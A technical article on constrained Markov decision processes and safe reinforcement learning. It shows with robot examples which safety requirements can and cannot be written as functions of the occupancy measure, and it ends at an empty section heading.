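# Safety requirements that cannot be expressed as functions of the occupancy measure

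## Markov decision processes, constraints and the occupancy measure

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which action to take at each step. Where safety matters, researchers also set limits, such as on the energy a robot may use or the time it may spend driving close to people. Such a limit usually caps an average over many runs. That average depends on one table of numbers, the occupancy measure, which gives the expected number of times the program takes each action in each situation.

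The table is popular because it turns a search over all possible behaviours into a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation* (2025) builds a learning algorithm on this formulation and presents it as accommodating a wide range of safety constraints. It does accommodate a wide range, but some requirements fall outside it, such as a budget that must hold on every run or a rule about the order of events. Which requirements are excluded, and why, depends on exactly what the table contains.

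### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Each state-action pair also has a reward and, in safety problems, a cost $c(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

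A warehouse robot has to get through an aisle to a loading dock. At each time step in the aisle, it drives either fast or slow. A fast step gets it to the dock with probability 0.6, and a slow step with probability 0.4. Otherwise it stays in the aisle and chooses again. The run ends when it reaches the dock. Each fast step adds one unit of risk to people nearby, and slow steps add none.

A trajectory is the sequence $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$ of states and actions in one complete run. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In the most general case it is history-dependent, meaning that the probability $\pi_t(a\mid h_t)$ of choosing action $a$ at step $t$ may depend on the whole history $h_t=(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t)$. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and possibly the time step, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state.

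This section uses two policies for the robot as examples. Under the *coin* policy, which is stationary, the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between fast and slow. Under the *repeat* policy, the robot drives fast on its first step with probability 0.6 and slow with probability 0.4, then keeps that speed until it reaches the dock. This policy is history-dependent because the robot has to remember its previous action, which the state "in the aisle" does not include.

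Once the MDP and the policy are fixed, every trajectory has a definite probability, which one gets by multiplying along the run:

$$\Pr(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_T)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_t(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

A theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea guarantees that these finite products extend to exactly one distribution over infinite trajectories, as RL Theory's online lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* explain. In the warehouse, the run "fast, slow, dock" has probability $0.5\cdot0.4\cdot0.5\cdot0.4=0.04$ under the coin policy and zero under the repeat policy.

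### Three ways of counting visits

The occupancy measure condenses the distribution over trajectories into one number per state-action pair, and the literature uses three versions of it. The most detailed keeps the time steps apart. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use this version for runs of a fixed length:

$$q_t(s,a)=\Pr(S_t=s,\,A_t=a).$$

Summing $q_t(s,a)$ over the whole run gives the undiscounted occupancy measure, $q(s,a)=\sum_t q_t(s,a)$, which is the expected number of times that action $a$ occurs in state $s$. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) note in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* that its total over all state-action pairs equals the expected length of the run. The measure therefore makes sense mainly for runs that end.

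For runs without an end, the standard remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later visits count for less:

$$q_\gamma(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(S_t=s,\,A_t=a).$$

We can think of $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues after each step. The table's entries now always sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and some authors multiply them by $1-\gamma$ to make the table a probability distribution.

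Here are all three versions for the robot, counting only the aisle:

| | Coin: fast | Coin: slow | Repeat: fast | Repeat: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Step 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Step 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.144 |
| Whole run, undiscounted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole run, discounted with γ = 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.938 | 0.870 |

The two policies have the same undiscounted occupancy measure, because each takes one fast step and one slow step on average, but their discounted and per-time-step measures differ. Saying that two policies have the same occupancy measure is therefore incomplete without specifying which version.

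### Expected costs are weighted sums

The total cost of a trajectory is the sum of the costs along it, discounted or not. It is a random quantity, because the trajectory is. Its average, though, needs nothing beyond the occupancy measure. To see this, write the cost at step $t$ as a sum over all pairs, in which only the pair that actually occurred contributes, and then take expectations term by term:

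$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(S_t=s,A_t=a)=\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,q_\gamma(s,a).$$

The derivation uses only the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms depend on one another. With infinitely many steps, it also requires swapping the sum and the expectation, which is valid for bounded costs and $\gamma<1$. The same calculation works for the other two versions.

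An expected-cost constraint, the standard kind in constrained MDPs, therefore has the form $\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,q_\gamma(s,a)\le d$ for some limit $d$. It is linear in the occupancy measure. In the warehouse, the undiscounted expected cost is the expected number of fast steps, which is 1 under either policy.

### The flow equations and the linear program

Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The robot cannot be in the aisle more often than it starts there or fails to leave. In general, visits to a state have to balance arrivals at it, and for the discounted version the balance reads

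$$\sum_a q_\gamma(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_\gamma(s,a)\quad\text{for every state }s',\qquad q_\gamma\ge 0.$$

The left side counts visits to $s'$, and the right side adds the runs that begin there to the (discounted) transitions into $s'$. In a finite MDP, the nonnegative solutions of these flow equations are exactly the occupancy measures that policies can achieve. The per-time-step version has one such balance for each step, $\sum_a q_{t+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_t(s,a)$, with $\sum_a q_0(s,a)=\mu(s)$ at the start. The undiscounted version sets $\gamma=1$ and omits the terminal state.

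Rewards, cost limits and flow equations are all linear in $q$, so the best policy under expected-cost constraints can be found with a linear program that maximises $\sum r(s,a)\,q(s,a)$ subject to the flow equations and $\sum c_i(s,a)\,q(s,a)\le d_i$ for each constraint $i$. The solution gives the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=q(s,a)/\sum_b q(s,b)$. For runs of $H$ steps, the program of Efroni and colleagues has one variable for each combination of state, action and time step, which is far fewer than the number of possible trajectories.

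In the warehouse example, let $f$ and $w$ be the expected numbers of fast and slow steps. The balance $f+w=1+0.4f+0.6w$ simplifies to $0.6f+0.4w=1$. If the robot should reach the dock as quickly as possible with at most one fast step on average, the program minimises $f+w$ subject to this balance and $f\le1$. Always driving fast would take 1.67 steps on average but violate the limit, while always driving slowly would take 2.5. The optimum is $f=w=1$, for an average of two steps. Dividing $f$ by $f+w$ gives a probability of one half for a fast step, which is the coin policy.

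The limits need not be linear. *Policy-Based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies constraints $g(q)\le0$, where $g$ can be any convex function of the discounted occupancy measure. One of its examples keeps the learned policy close to a known safe one by capping the distance between their occupancy measures. The same constraint can be applied to the robot's undiscounted table, with "always slow" as the safe policy. A cap of 0.9 on the straight-line distance then allows about half a fast step per run.

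Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, trace the optimisation of nonlinear functions of state-action frequencies back to operations research, where the early cases included inventory problems in the 1960s. They also point out that a nonlinear objective cannot be split into contributions from single steps, so the Bellman equations, the step-by-step recursions on which most reinforcement learning algorithms rely, no longer apply.

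### Every policy has a memoryless twin

History-dependent policies can do things that stationary ones cannot, as the robot that sticks with its first speed shows. It is surprising, then, that they achieve no additional occupancy measures. For every policy, however much it depends on the past, there is a stationary Markov policy with the same discounted occupancy measure, and the same division produces it:

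$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{q_\gamma(s,a)}{\sum_b q_\gamma(s,b)}.$$

In states with zero occupancy, the twin's action probabilities can be arbitrary. For the repeat policy with $\gamma=0.9$, the twin drives fast with probability $0.938/(0.938+0.870)\approx0.52$ at every step. With undiscounted occupancies, the probability is exactly one half, so the twin is the coin policy.

The reason lies in the flow equations. Their derivation never asks how a policy picks its actions, only how often each pair occurs, so history-dependent policies satisfy them as well. Write $x(s)=\sum_a q_\gamma(s,a)$ for the occupancy of a state. By the definition of $\pi'$ we have $q_\gamma(s,a)=x(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s)$, and substituting this into the flow equations gives

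$$x(s')=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_s x(s)\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

The state occupancies of $\pi'$ solve the same system, which has only one solution because $\gamma<1$. The two sets of state occupancies are therefore equal, and multiplying by $\pi'(a\mid s)$ shows that the state-action occupancies are equal too.

The twin depends on where runs start because, according to RL Theory, a single memoryless policy cannot in general match a history-dependent one from every starting state at once. To match the occupancy measure at each time step, the twin's action probabilities must also depend on the time step. For example, the twin of the repeat policy drives fast with probability 0.6 at step 0, 0.5 at step 1 and 0.4 at step 2. According to the survey chapter *Total Reward Criteria*, Derman and Strauch proved that any policy has an equivalent randomised Markov policy of this kind for a given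 initial state.

The stationary version of the result is older than its recent presentations suggest. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, gave a general proof motivated by modern practice, where ensembles of policies, or policies that change while they collect data, are history-dependent as a whole even if each part is memoryless. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, acknowledged that textbooks had reported the result for countable state spaces for decades, but claimed the extension to continuous ones as new. That extension also seems to be older, at least with discounting. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, had already credited the proof to Borkar (1988), observed that Borkar's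 argument carries over to continuous spaces, and listed Piunovskiy (1997) and Feinberg and Rothblum (2012) among those who had stated the result for such spaces.

The theorem needs a finiteness condition. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman require the occupancy measure to be sigma-finite, which means that the set of state-action pairs can be divided into countably many pieces, each with finite occupancy. Discounted occupancy measures always meet this condition because their total is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Without discounting, Feinberg and colleagues confirm that the theorem holds if every policy reaches the end of the run within a bounded expected number of steps. The theorem can fail without that bound. Feinberg and Sonin (1996), in *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards*, constructed undiscounted examples of policies whose occupancy measure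 no stationary policy shares, even though the policies are transient, which roughly means that they visit each state a finite number of times on average.

### What the formalism gives in return

The set of achievable occupancy measures is convex. If a robot picks one of two policies at random before it sets out, its occupancy measure is the weighted average of the two policies' measures, and by the theorem some memoryless policy achieves that average. Linear or convex constraints leave a convex subset, so any locally best occupancy measure is also globally best. Even the simplest problems are not convex when the search is over the policy's action probabilities, so the same guarantee does not follow.

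Convexity also gives strong duality, which lets a penalty replace a constraint. Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ time steps for every fast step beyond the permitted average of one, and minimises time plus penalties with no limit on fast steps. At $\lambda=0.5$ the minimum sum is 2, which is also the optimum of the constrained problem. For linear constraints with undiscounted total costs, Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that the two values are equal under suitable conditions. Ying and colleagues show the same for convex constraints if some policy satisfies them strictly (Slater's condition). Many practical algorithms for safe reinforcement learning work this way, raising the penalty while the constraint is violated and lowering it otherwise.

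However, the value of $\lambda$ does not determine the policy. At $\lambda=0.5$, always fast, always slow and every mixture of the two are equally good for the robot, and only the limit selects the policy that flips the coin. Constrained problems often have no deterministic optimum, but the amount of randomness they need is small. Feinberg and colleagues show that, with $m$ expected-cost constraints, an optimal occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of at most $m+1$ deterministic stationary policies. In the warehouse $m=1$, and the weights are 0.6 on always fast and 0.4 on always slow.

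Memory, however, is unnecessary. If a history-dependent policy is optimal, the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure has the same expected reward and expected costs, so it is also optimal. Feinberg and colleagues use this argument to prove that discounted problems with expected-cost constraints have stationary optimal policies, under mild continuity and growth conditions. A designer who accepts such constraints can ignore history-dependent policies, but must then treat policies with the same occupancy measure as equally safe, even when their trajectories look quite different.

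## Two policies with the same occupancy measure and different safety

The warehouse robot's coin and repeat policies have the same undiscounted occupancy measure, but the probability of more than one fast step in a run is about 0.20 under the coin policy and 0.24 under the repeat policy. Only the coin policy satisfies a rule that this probability must stay below 0.22, so the rule cannot be expressed as a function of the undiscounted occupancy measure.

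### The test

Two policies are occupancy-equivalent if they have the same occupancy measure. Suppose a designer writes a safety requirement as $g(q)\le 0$, where $q$ is a policy's occupancy measure and $g$ is some function.

1. A function has exactly one value for each input, so $g(q)$ is the same for occupancy-equivalent policies.
2. Either all of these policies satisfy $g(q)\le 0$, then, or none of them does.
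3. If one of them meets the requirement and another violates it, $g$ misclassifies at least one of the two.

One such pair is enough to prove that no function of the occupancy measure expresses the requirement in that MDP. This holds for any $g$, even a nonlinear or discontinuous one, so moving from a linear program to convex constraints, like those of Ying and colleagues, does not help.

The converse also holds. If no such pair exists, the requirement is expressed by the function $g$ that equals 0 for the occupancy measures of acceptable policies and 1 for all others, although this $g$ may be useless for optimisation.

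The two policies must have the same occupancy measure in the version that the constraint uses. The coin and repeat policies differ at individual time steps, so a function of the per-time-step measure could still distinguish them. Policies with the same per-time-step measure also have the same discounted and undiscounted measures, because both are sums over the time steps. If two such policies differ in safety, no function of any of the three measures can express the safety requirement.

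### Two deliveries

Another robot makes exactly two deliveries per shift. It drives each one either fast, at a cost of 1, or slowly, at no cost. Nothing else about its situation changes, so the MDP has one state and two time steps. Here are three policies for it:

- *Independent*: the robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery.
- *Switch*: it tosses the coin once, before the first delivery, and does the opposite on the second.
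- *Stick*: it tosses the coin once and makes both deliveries at the same speed.

Under all three policies, each delivery is fast with probability 1/2, so the occupancy measures agree at every time step. But the total cost has a different distribution under each policy. It is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 under *independent*, always 1 under *switch*, and either 0 or 2 with equal probability under *stick*.

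| | Independent | Switch | Stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of driving fast, at each step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected total cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the total cost exceeds 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Variance of the total cost | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean total cost over the worst half of runs | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of never driving fast twice | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The worst half of runs under *independent* consists of the quarter that cost 2 and another quarter that cost 1, so its mean cost is 1.5. Each of the last four rows gives a requirement that fails the test. For example, only *switch* meets a budget of 1 that must hold on every run, and only *stick* exceeds a variance limit of 0.6.

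The two policies differ in how the speeds of the two deliveries are correlated. Let $p$ be the probability that both are fast. Since each is fast half the time, both are slow with probability $p$ as well, and exactly one is fast with probability $1-2p$. The last four rows of the table are then $p$, $2p$, $1+2p$ and $1-p$. The occupancy measure does not determine $p$, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1/2. It leaves out far more information about longer runs. With ten deliveries, specifying the distribution over trajectories takes 1,023 independent numbers, while the per-time-step occupancy measure has only ten.

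The usual procedure for turning an occupancy measure into a policy does not pick the safest policy with that measure either. Suppose that fast deliveries earn more and the designer caps the expected total cost at 1. The best undiscounted occupancy measure has an average of one fast and one slow delivery per shift. Dividing each of these occupancies by their sum gives each type of delivery a probability of 1/2, which is the policy *independent*. Its cost exceeds 1 in a quarter of all shifts, although *switch* earns the same on average and its cost never exceeds 1.

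*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* contains a similar pair in which run length varies. There is one state, with one action that continues the run and another that ends it. The original policy continues exactly $n$ times and then stops, while its stationary twin stops at random, with geometrically distributed run lengths. With $n=9$ and no discounting, the twin stops with probability 1/10 at every step. If every run has to end within ten steps, the original policy always complies and the twin fails in about 35% of runs. (These two policies do differ at individual time steps.) The paper also proves that every trajectory of the original policy remains possible under the twin, so replacing a policy with its twin can introduce unsafe trajectories but cannot eliminate any.

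A constraint can use a measure of tail risk and still treat all three delivery policies alike. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst half. It applies CVaR to the rewards of single steps, weighted by the discounted occupancy measure, instead of to the total over a run. Half of all deliveries have a cost of 1, so the mean over the worst half of *deliveries* is 1 under every policy in the table, while the mean over the worst half of *shifts* ranges from 1 to 2. Lee and colleagues chose the per-step version to limit risk at each stage, and it lets them use standard algorithms with a modified reward, but it does not limit how bad a whole run can get.

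### If policies have no memory

Some papers treat the occupancy measure as a full description of a policy. Lee and colleagues write that two policies with the same occupancy measure must be the same. *AutoQD* (2025), which presents a method for discovering policies with diverse behaviours, cites the one-to-one correspondence between Markovian policies and occupancy measures and calls the occupancy measure "a complete characterization of policy behavior". If that were true of all policies, no two policies with the same occupancy measure could differ in safety.

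It is true of stationary policies. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two stationary policies in a finite environment have the same discounted occupancy measure if and only if they have the same distribution over trajectories. The interesting direction rests on a ratio. For a stationary policy,

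$$\frac{q_\gamma(s,a_1)}{q_\gamma(s,a_2)}=\frac{\pi(a_1\mid s)}{\pi(a_2\mid s)},$$

because the visits to $s$ cancel. If two policies choose differently in a state that they visit, some ratio of this kind differs, and so do their occupancy measures. The visits cancel only because the action probabilities are the same on every visit, and Subramani and colleagues note that the proof needs stationary policies for this reason.

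If a designer considers only stationary policies, every requirement on the distribution over trajectories is therefore a function of the occupancy measure. This objection is serious because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce only stationary policies. Of the three delivery policies, only *independent* is stationary, and no other stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. The objection is mathematically correct, but the functions it proves to exist are of little use.

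One problem is that these functions depend on the dynamics. The formula for expected cost, $\sum c(s,a)\,q(s,a)$, is the same in every MDP, but no such formula exists for the probability of driving fast more than once. A stationary policy that averages one fast and one slow step drives fast more than once with probability 1/4 in the delivery problem and about 0.20 in the aisle, although the two undiscounted occupancy tables contain the same numbers. To write down the right function, the designer has to know the transition probabilities, recover the policy from $q$, and then work out the policy's distribution over trajectories, which doesn't require $q$ once the policy is known.

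These functions are also not convex in general. Let $x$ be the probability with which a stationary policy drives fast on each delivery. The variance of the total cost is $2x(1-x)$, so a variance limit of 0.32 permits only $x\le0.2$ or $x\ge0.8$. A search that starts in one of these ranges may never find a better policy in the other. Always driving fast and always driving slowly both have zero variance, but the average of their occupancy measures belongs to *independent*, whose variance of 1/2 is over the limit. Tossing a coin before the shift to choose between always fast and always slow gives the *stick* policy, whose variance of 1 is also over the limit. Some requirements are still convex, such as a limit on the probability of two fast deliveries, which is $x^2$, so the limit only caps $x$.

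Worse, there may be no safe stationary policy. Suppose the robot cannot choose its speed on the first delivery. Half the shifts start with an urgent order that has to go fast, and the other half with a fragile order that has to go slowly. The second delivery is the same in both cases, and its state does not record what came before. A deadline requires at least one fast delivery per shift, and a risk limit allows at most one. If the robot drives fast on the second delivery with probability $y$, regardless of the first, it fails with probability $\tfrac12 y+\tfrac12(1-y)=\tfrac12$. So every Markov policy, even one that uses the time step, fails in half the shifts. A robot that remembers its first speed and uses the other speed on the second delivery never fails.

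### What a single reward function can express

Two papers give formal results on what different kinds of objective can express, but these results are easy to overinterpret. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study which rankings of all stationary policies, from worst to best, come from the expected return of a single Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state and action. They prove that when a ranking depends on the expected returns of several rewards, a single reward can reproduce it only if a weighted sum of those rewards does.

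A single Markovian reward cannot express the ranking "raise one expected return to a threshold, then maximise another", except in degenerate cases. This ranking is close to the objective of a constrained MDP, and it depends on the policy only through two expected returns. Both returns are linear in the discounted occupancy measure, a fact Skalse and Abate use in their proof, so the ranking is still a function of that measure.

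Their result on risk concerns individual trajectories. If the discounted returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ of two reward functions put all trajectories in the same order, and $\gamma\ge0.5$, then $G_1=b\,G_2+a$ for some constants $a$ and $b>0$. Economists usually model risk aversion by applying a curved utility function to the outcome, but the theorem implies that no Markovian reward has a return equal to an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another nontrivial reward's return.

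The proof uses the discounted number of visits to each state-action pair along one trajectory. The return is linear in these counts, which sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma\ge0.5$, every number from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$ is a sum of distinct powers of $\gamma$, so a trajectory that uses only two pairs can divide the total between them in any proportion. The possible counts therefore fill line segments, and two linear functions that rank all points on these segments identically can differ only in scale and offset.

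The phrase "all trajectories" includes those that are impossible under a given MDP's dynamics. In a tree-shaped MDP, where only one path leads to each leaf, a suitable reward can produce any transformation of the return. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the same reward would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere.

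The theorem is not about general functions of the occupancy measure, and its authors leave the expressivity of convex reinforcement learning to future work. The delivery problem gives a matching result once history-dependent policies are allowed. For any utility function $f$ of the total cost $C$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(C)]=f(1)+p\,\big(f(0)-2f(1)+f(2)\big).$$

This expectation depends on the missing number $p$ unless $f(0)$, $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ lie on a straight line. If $f$ is straight there but bends somewhere else, we can change the costs of the two actions so that the three possible totals fall around the bend. Therefore, the only continuous utilities whose expectation is a function of the occupancy measure in every such problem are those of the form $a+bC$.

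An objective can fail the test and still have an optimal policy that needs no memory. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) consider the entropic risk measure, $\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta C}]$, which penalises bad outcomes more heavily as $\beta$ grows. Its exponential utility gives the three delivery policies different values, but they note that for ordinary total costs some deterministic Markov policy minimises it. An optimiser can then ignore history-dependent policies, though it still cannot calculate the objective from the occupancy measure.

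Santos and colleagues study a broader problem in which the objective can be a nonlinear function of visit frequencies. They replace the expected occupancy measure with a separate table for each run, so the table is random. Every run's table has one fast and one slow delivery under *switch*, and two of the same kind under *stick*. They calculate the objective for each run and then apply the entropic risk measure to the resulting distribution. One of their examples is a robot that should explore three rooms evenly but may suffer permanent damage on the way to one of them. Trying to reach that room gives better coverage on some runs and worse coverage on others, and whether the robot should try depends on the risk measure. The optimal policy for objectives of this kind may need memory.

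### Seventeen kinds of objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. One is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of stationary policies that the other can. By this standard, functions of the discounted occupancy measure and functions of the whole distribution over trajectories are equally expressive. Both are more expressive than linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about the order and recurrence of events, and reward machines, small automata that change the reward function according to what has happened so far in a run.

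This follows from the ratio argument and, like that argument, holds only for stationary policies, so it does not refute the test. In an appendix, Subramani and colleagues point out that a reward machine can give different rewards to history-dependent policies with the same occupancy measure. For the deliveries, two machine states are enough. The machine records whether the robot has already driven fast and, if so, subtracts 1 for another fast delivery. The expected reward is $-p$, which is $-1/4$ for *independent*, 0 for *switch* and $-1/2$ for *stick*. No ranking based on the occupancy measure can reproduce this order. Occupancy measures are near the top of the hierarchy for stationary policies, but once history-dependent policies are allowed, they cannot express everything that reward machines can.

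Their comparison for history-dependent policies is incomplete and does not settle whether rankings of occupancy measures can express every LTL objective. The delivery example shows that they cannot, since "never drive fast twice in a row" is an LTL rule that the three policies satisfy with probabilities 3/4, 1 and 1/2.

Objectives that score each trajectory and average the scores cannot replace functions of the occupancy measure either. Subramani and colleagues prove that such an average cannot express a threshold on expected return when all policies above the threshold count as equally good. Their proof covers stationary policies, but the result extends to any larger set that includes them. A limit on expected cost is such a threshold. If the limit is 1, policies with expected costs of 0.2 and 0.9 are equally acceptable, and the occupancy measure is enough to check both.

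## Strict-looking requirements that the occupancy measure can express

Some rules that must hold on every run are linear constraints on the occupancy measure. A single step can break the rule "never drive fast in the aisle", so the warehouse robot obeys it with probability one exactly when its occupancy for fast driving is zero. "Never drive fast twice" is less strict, but no function of the occupancy measure expresses it for the delivery robot, because breaking it takes two steps that the occupancy measure records separately.

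### Forbidden states and actions

Let $N$ be the number of times that a run uses a forbidden state-action pair $(s,a)$. The undiscounted occupancy $q(s,a)$ is the average of $N$ over runs. Since $N$ is never negative, its average can be zero only if $N$ itself is zero with probability one:

$$\Pr(\text{the run never uses }(s,a))=1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q(s,a)=0.$$

The same holds for the discounted measure, because every weight $\gamma^t$ is positive. It also holds for the per-time-step measure if the entries for all steps are zero. To forbid a whole state, the designer requires zero occupancy for every action in that state. A policy's memoryless twin has zero occupancy for the same state-action pairs, so replacing a policy with its twin cannot lead the robot into a forbidden state, though it can introduce other unsafe trajectories.

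The flow equations carry the constraint backwards. For a forbidden state $u$, the discounted equation becomes

$$0=\mu(u)+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(u\mid s,a)\,q_\gamma(s,a).$$

No term on the right is negative, so all of them must be zero. The linear program also rules out every action that has any chance of leading to $u$. Suppose every action on a wet patch beside a stairwell can end in a fall. The patch then gets zero occupancy, and so do all actions that might take the robot onto it. If the same reasoning forces zero occupancy on a possible starting state, the program has no solution, and no policy can guarantee safety.

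This kind of constraint depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) uses it for learning without a model. The paper proves that checking whether a state-action pair is safe under a given policy amounts to finding the probability of a forbidden transition later. Its algorithm receives a "damage" signal alongside the reward and learns from it which pairs to avoid.

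Some requirements called state constraints are less strict than this. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the term for a limit on the expected discounted number of visits to unsafe states. Only a limit of zero means "never enter". Without discounting, a limit of 0.1 permits one visit in every tenth run, or ten visits in every hundredth.

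### Limits at each time step

Requiring the cost of every step to stay within a cap with probability one forbids all state-action pairs that cost more than the cap. If the cap is constant, any version of the occupancy measure can express this requirement. Wachi and colleagues also consider caps that change over time, such as a speed limit that changes during a drive. A pair may then be acceptable at one step and forbidden at another, so the constraint needs the per-time-step measure. It is $q_t(s,a)=0$ whenever $c(s,a)$ exceeds the cap $\xi_t$. This argument requires the caps to be fixed in advance. It does not cover a cap equal to what remains of a total budget, because that cap depends on the run so far.

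The per-time-step measure can also express weaker limits. A limit on the expected cost at step $t$ is $\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,q_t(s,a)\le\xi_t$. For a set $U$ of unsafe states, a limit on the probability of being in $U$ at step $t$ is

$$\Pr(S_t\in U)=\sum_{s\in U}\sum_a q_t(s,a)\le\delta_t.$$

The other two versions are not enough. Suppose the warehouse robot may drive fast on its first step with probability at most 0.55. The repeat policy violates this limit because it drives fast on the first step with probability 0.6. Its undiscounted twin, the coin policy, does so with probability 0.5, and its discounted twin for $\gamma=0.9$ does so with probability about 0.52, so both comply.

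Limiting an event's probability at each step does not impose the same limit on the whole run, unless the limit is zero. An event with probability zero at every step has probability zero of ever happening. In contrast, all three delivery policies drive fast with probability 1/2 on each delivery, but the probability of driving fast at least once is 3/4 for *independent*, 1 for *switch* and 1/2 for *stick*.

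Control theorists have long studied limits on the state distribution at every step. *Control Design for Markov Chains under Safety Constraints* (2012) credits Arapostathis and co-workers with a series of papers that required the probability of each state to stay between a lower and an upper bound at all times. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, added a reward to maximise. One of their motivating examples is a group of vehicles that search a disaster area and must not be in certain regions too often.

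They optimised the action probabilities directly, which made the problem hard. The state distribution at step $t$ depends on the product of the action probabilities at all earlier steps, so the limits are not convex in these variables. Ordinary backward induction also fails, because a limit on the distribution links the choices made in different states. Their algorithm considers only action rules that keep every permitted distribution within the limits. The policy it finds satisfies the constraints and guarantees a minimum reward, but may not be optimal.

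The limits are linear in the per-time-step occupancies, so a linear program finds the exact optimum for a known starting distribution. The 2015 method still has the advantage that one policy works for every permitted starting distribution.

### Failures that can happen only once

A limit on the probability of ever failing looks like a requirement on whole trajectories. It is nevertheless linear in the undiscounted occupancy measure if the unsafe states are absorbing, meaning that a run cannot leave them. The number of times a run enters $U$ is then either 0 or 1, and the average of such a number is the probability that it equals 1. Counting the entries gives

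$$\Pr(\text{fail})=\mu(U)+\sum_{s\notin U}\sum_a q(s,a)\,P(U\mid s,a),$$

where $P(U\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving into $U$ in one step. If every fast step has a 1% chance of a collision that ends the run, the probability of a collision is 0.01 times the expected number of fast steps. It doesn't matter whether a policy spreads these steps evenly over its runs or concentrates them in a few. (If a run could leave the unsafe states and enter them again, the expected number of entries could exceed the probability of failure.)

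Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, obtain the same result by assigning a cost of 1 when a run moves from an error state to an extra final state. The total cost is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the risk. They apply this to a tank that feeds a distillation column. The tank's fluid level and the concentrations of two substances in it must stay within set ranges for the whole run with a given probability. Their simulation ends the run at the first violation, since one violation is enough to make the run a failure.

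A requirement can set minimum probabilities for several outcomes at once. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) proves that if some policy reaches each of several absorbing targets with at least its required probability, then a memoryless randomised policy does too, and a linear program can find it. Checking whether one set of minimums can be met takes polynomial time, but the number of corners on the complete trade-off curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even with two targets.

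A deadline makes the calculation even simpler. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) modifies the system so that the probability of becoming unsafe within $n$ steps equals the probability of being in an unsafe state at step $n$. When unsafe states are absorbing, the per-time-step measure at step $n$ alone therefore gives the risk.

If runs never end, the undiscounted occupancies of safe states can be infinite, and the usual linear program then fails. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues use long-run averages instead in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025). They make unsafe states absorbing and give a reward of 1 for every step in a safe state. A run that never fails has an average reward of 1, and a run that fails has an average of 0, however late the failure comes. The expected average is therefore the probability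 of staying safe forever. It is linear in the long-run visit frequencies, so a linear program can maximise it without a discount factor. In tests on two standard control problems, the double integrator and the inverted pendulum, this method converged faster and gave better solutions than an earlier discounted method.

### Discounting breaks the last case

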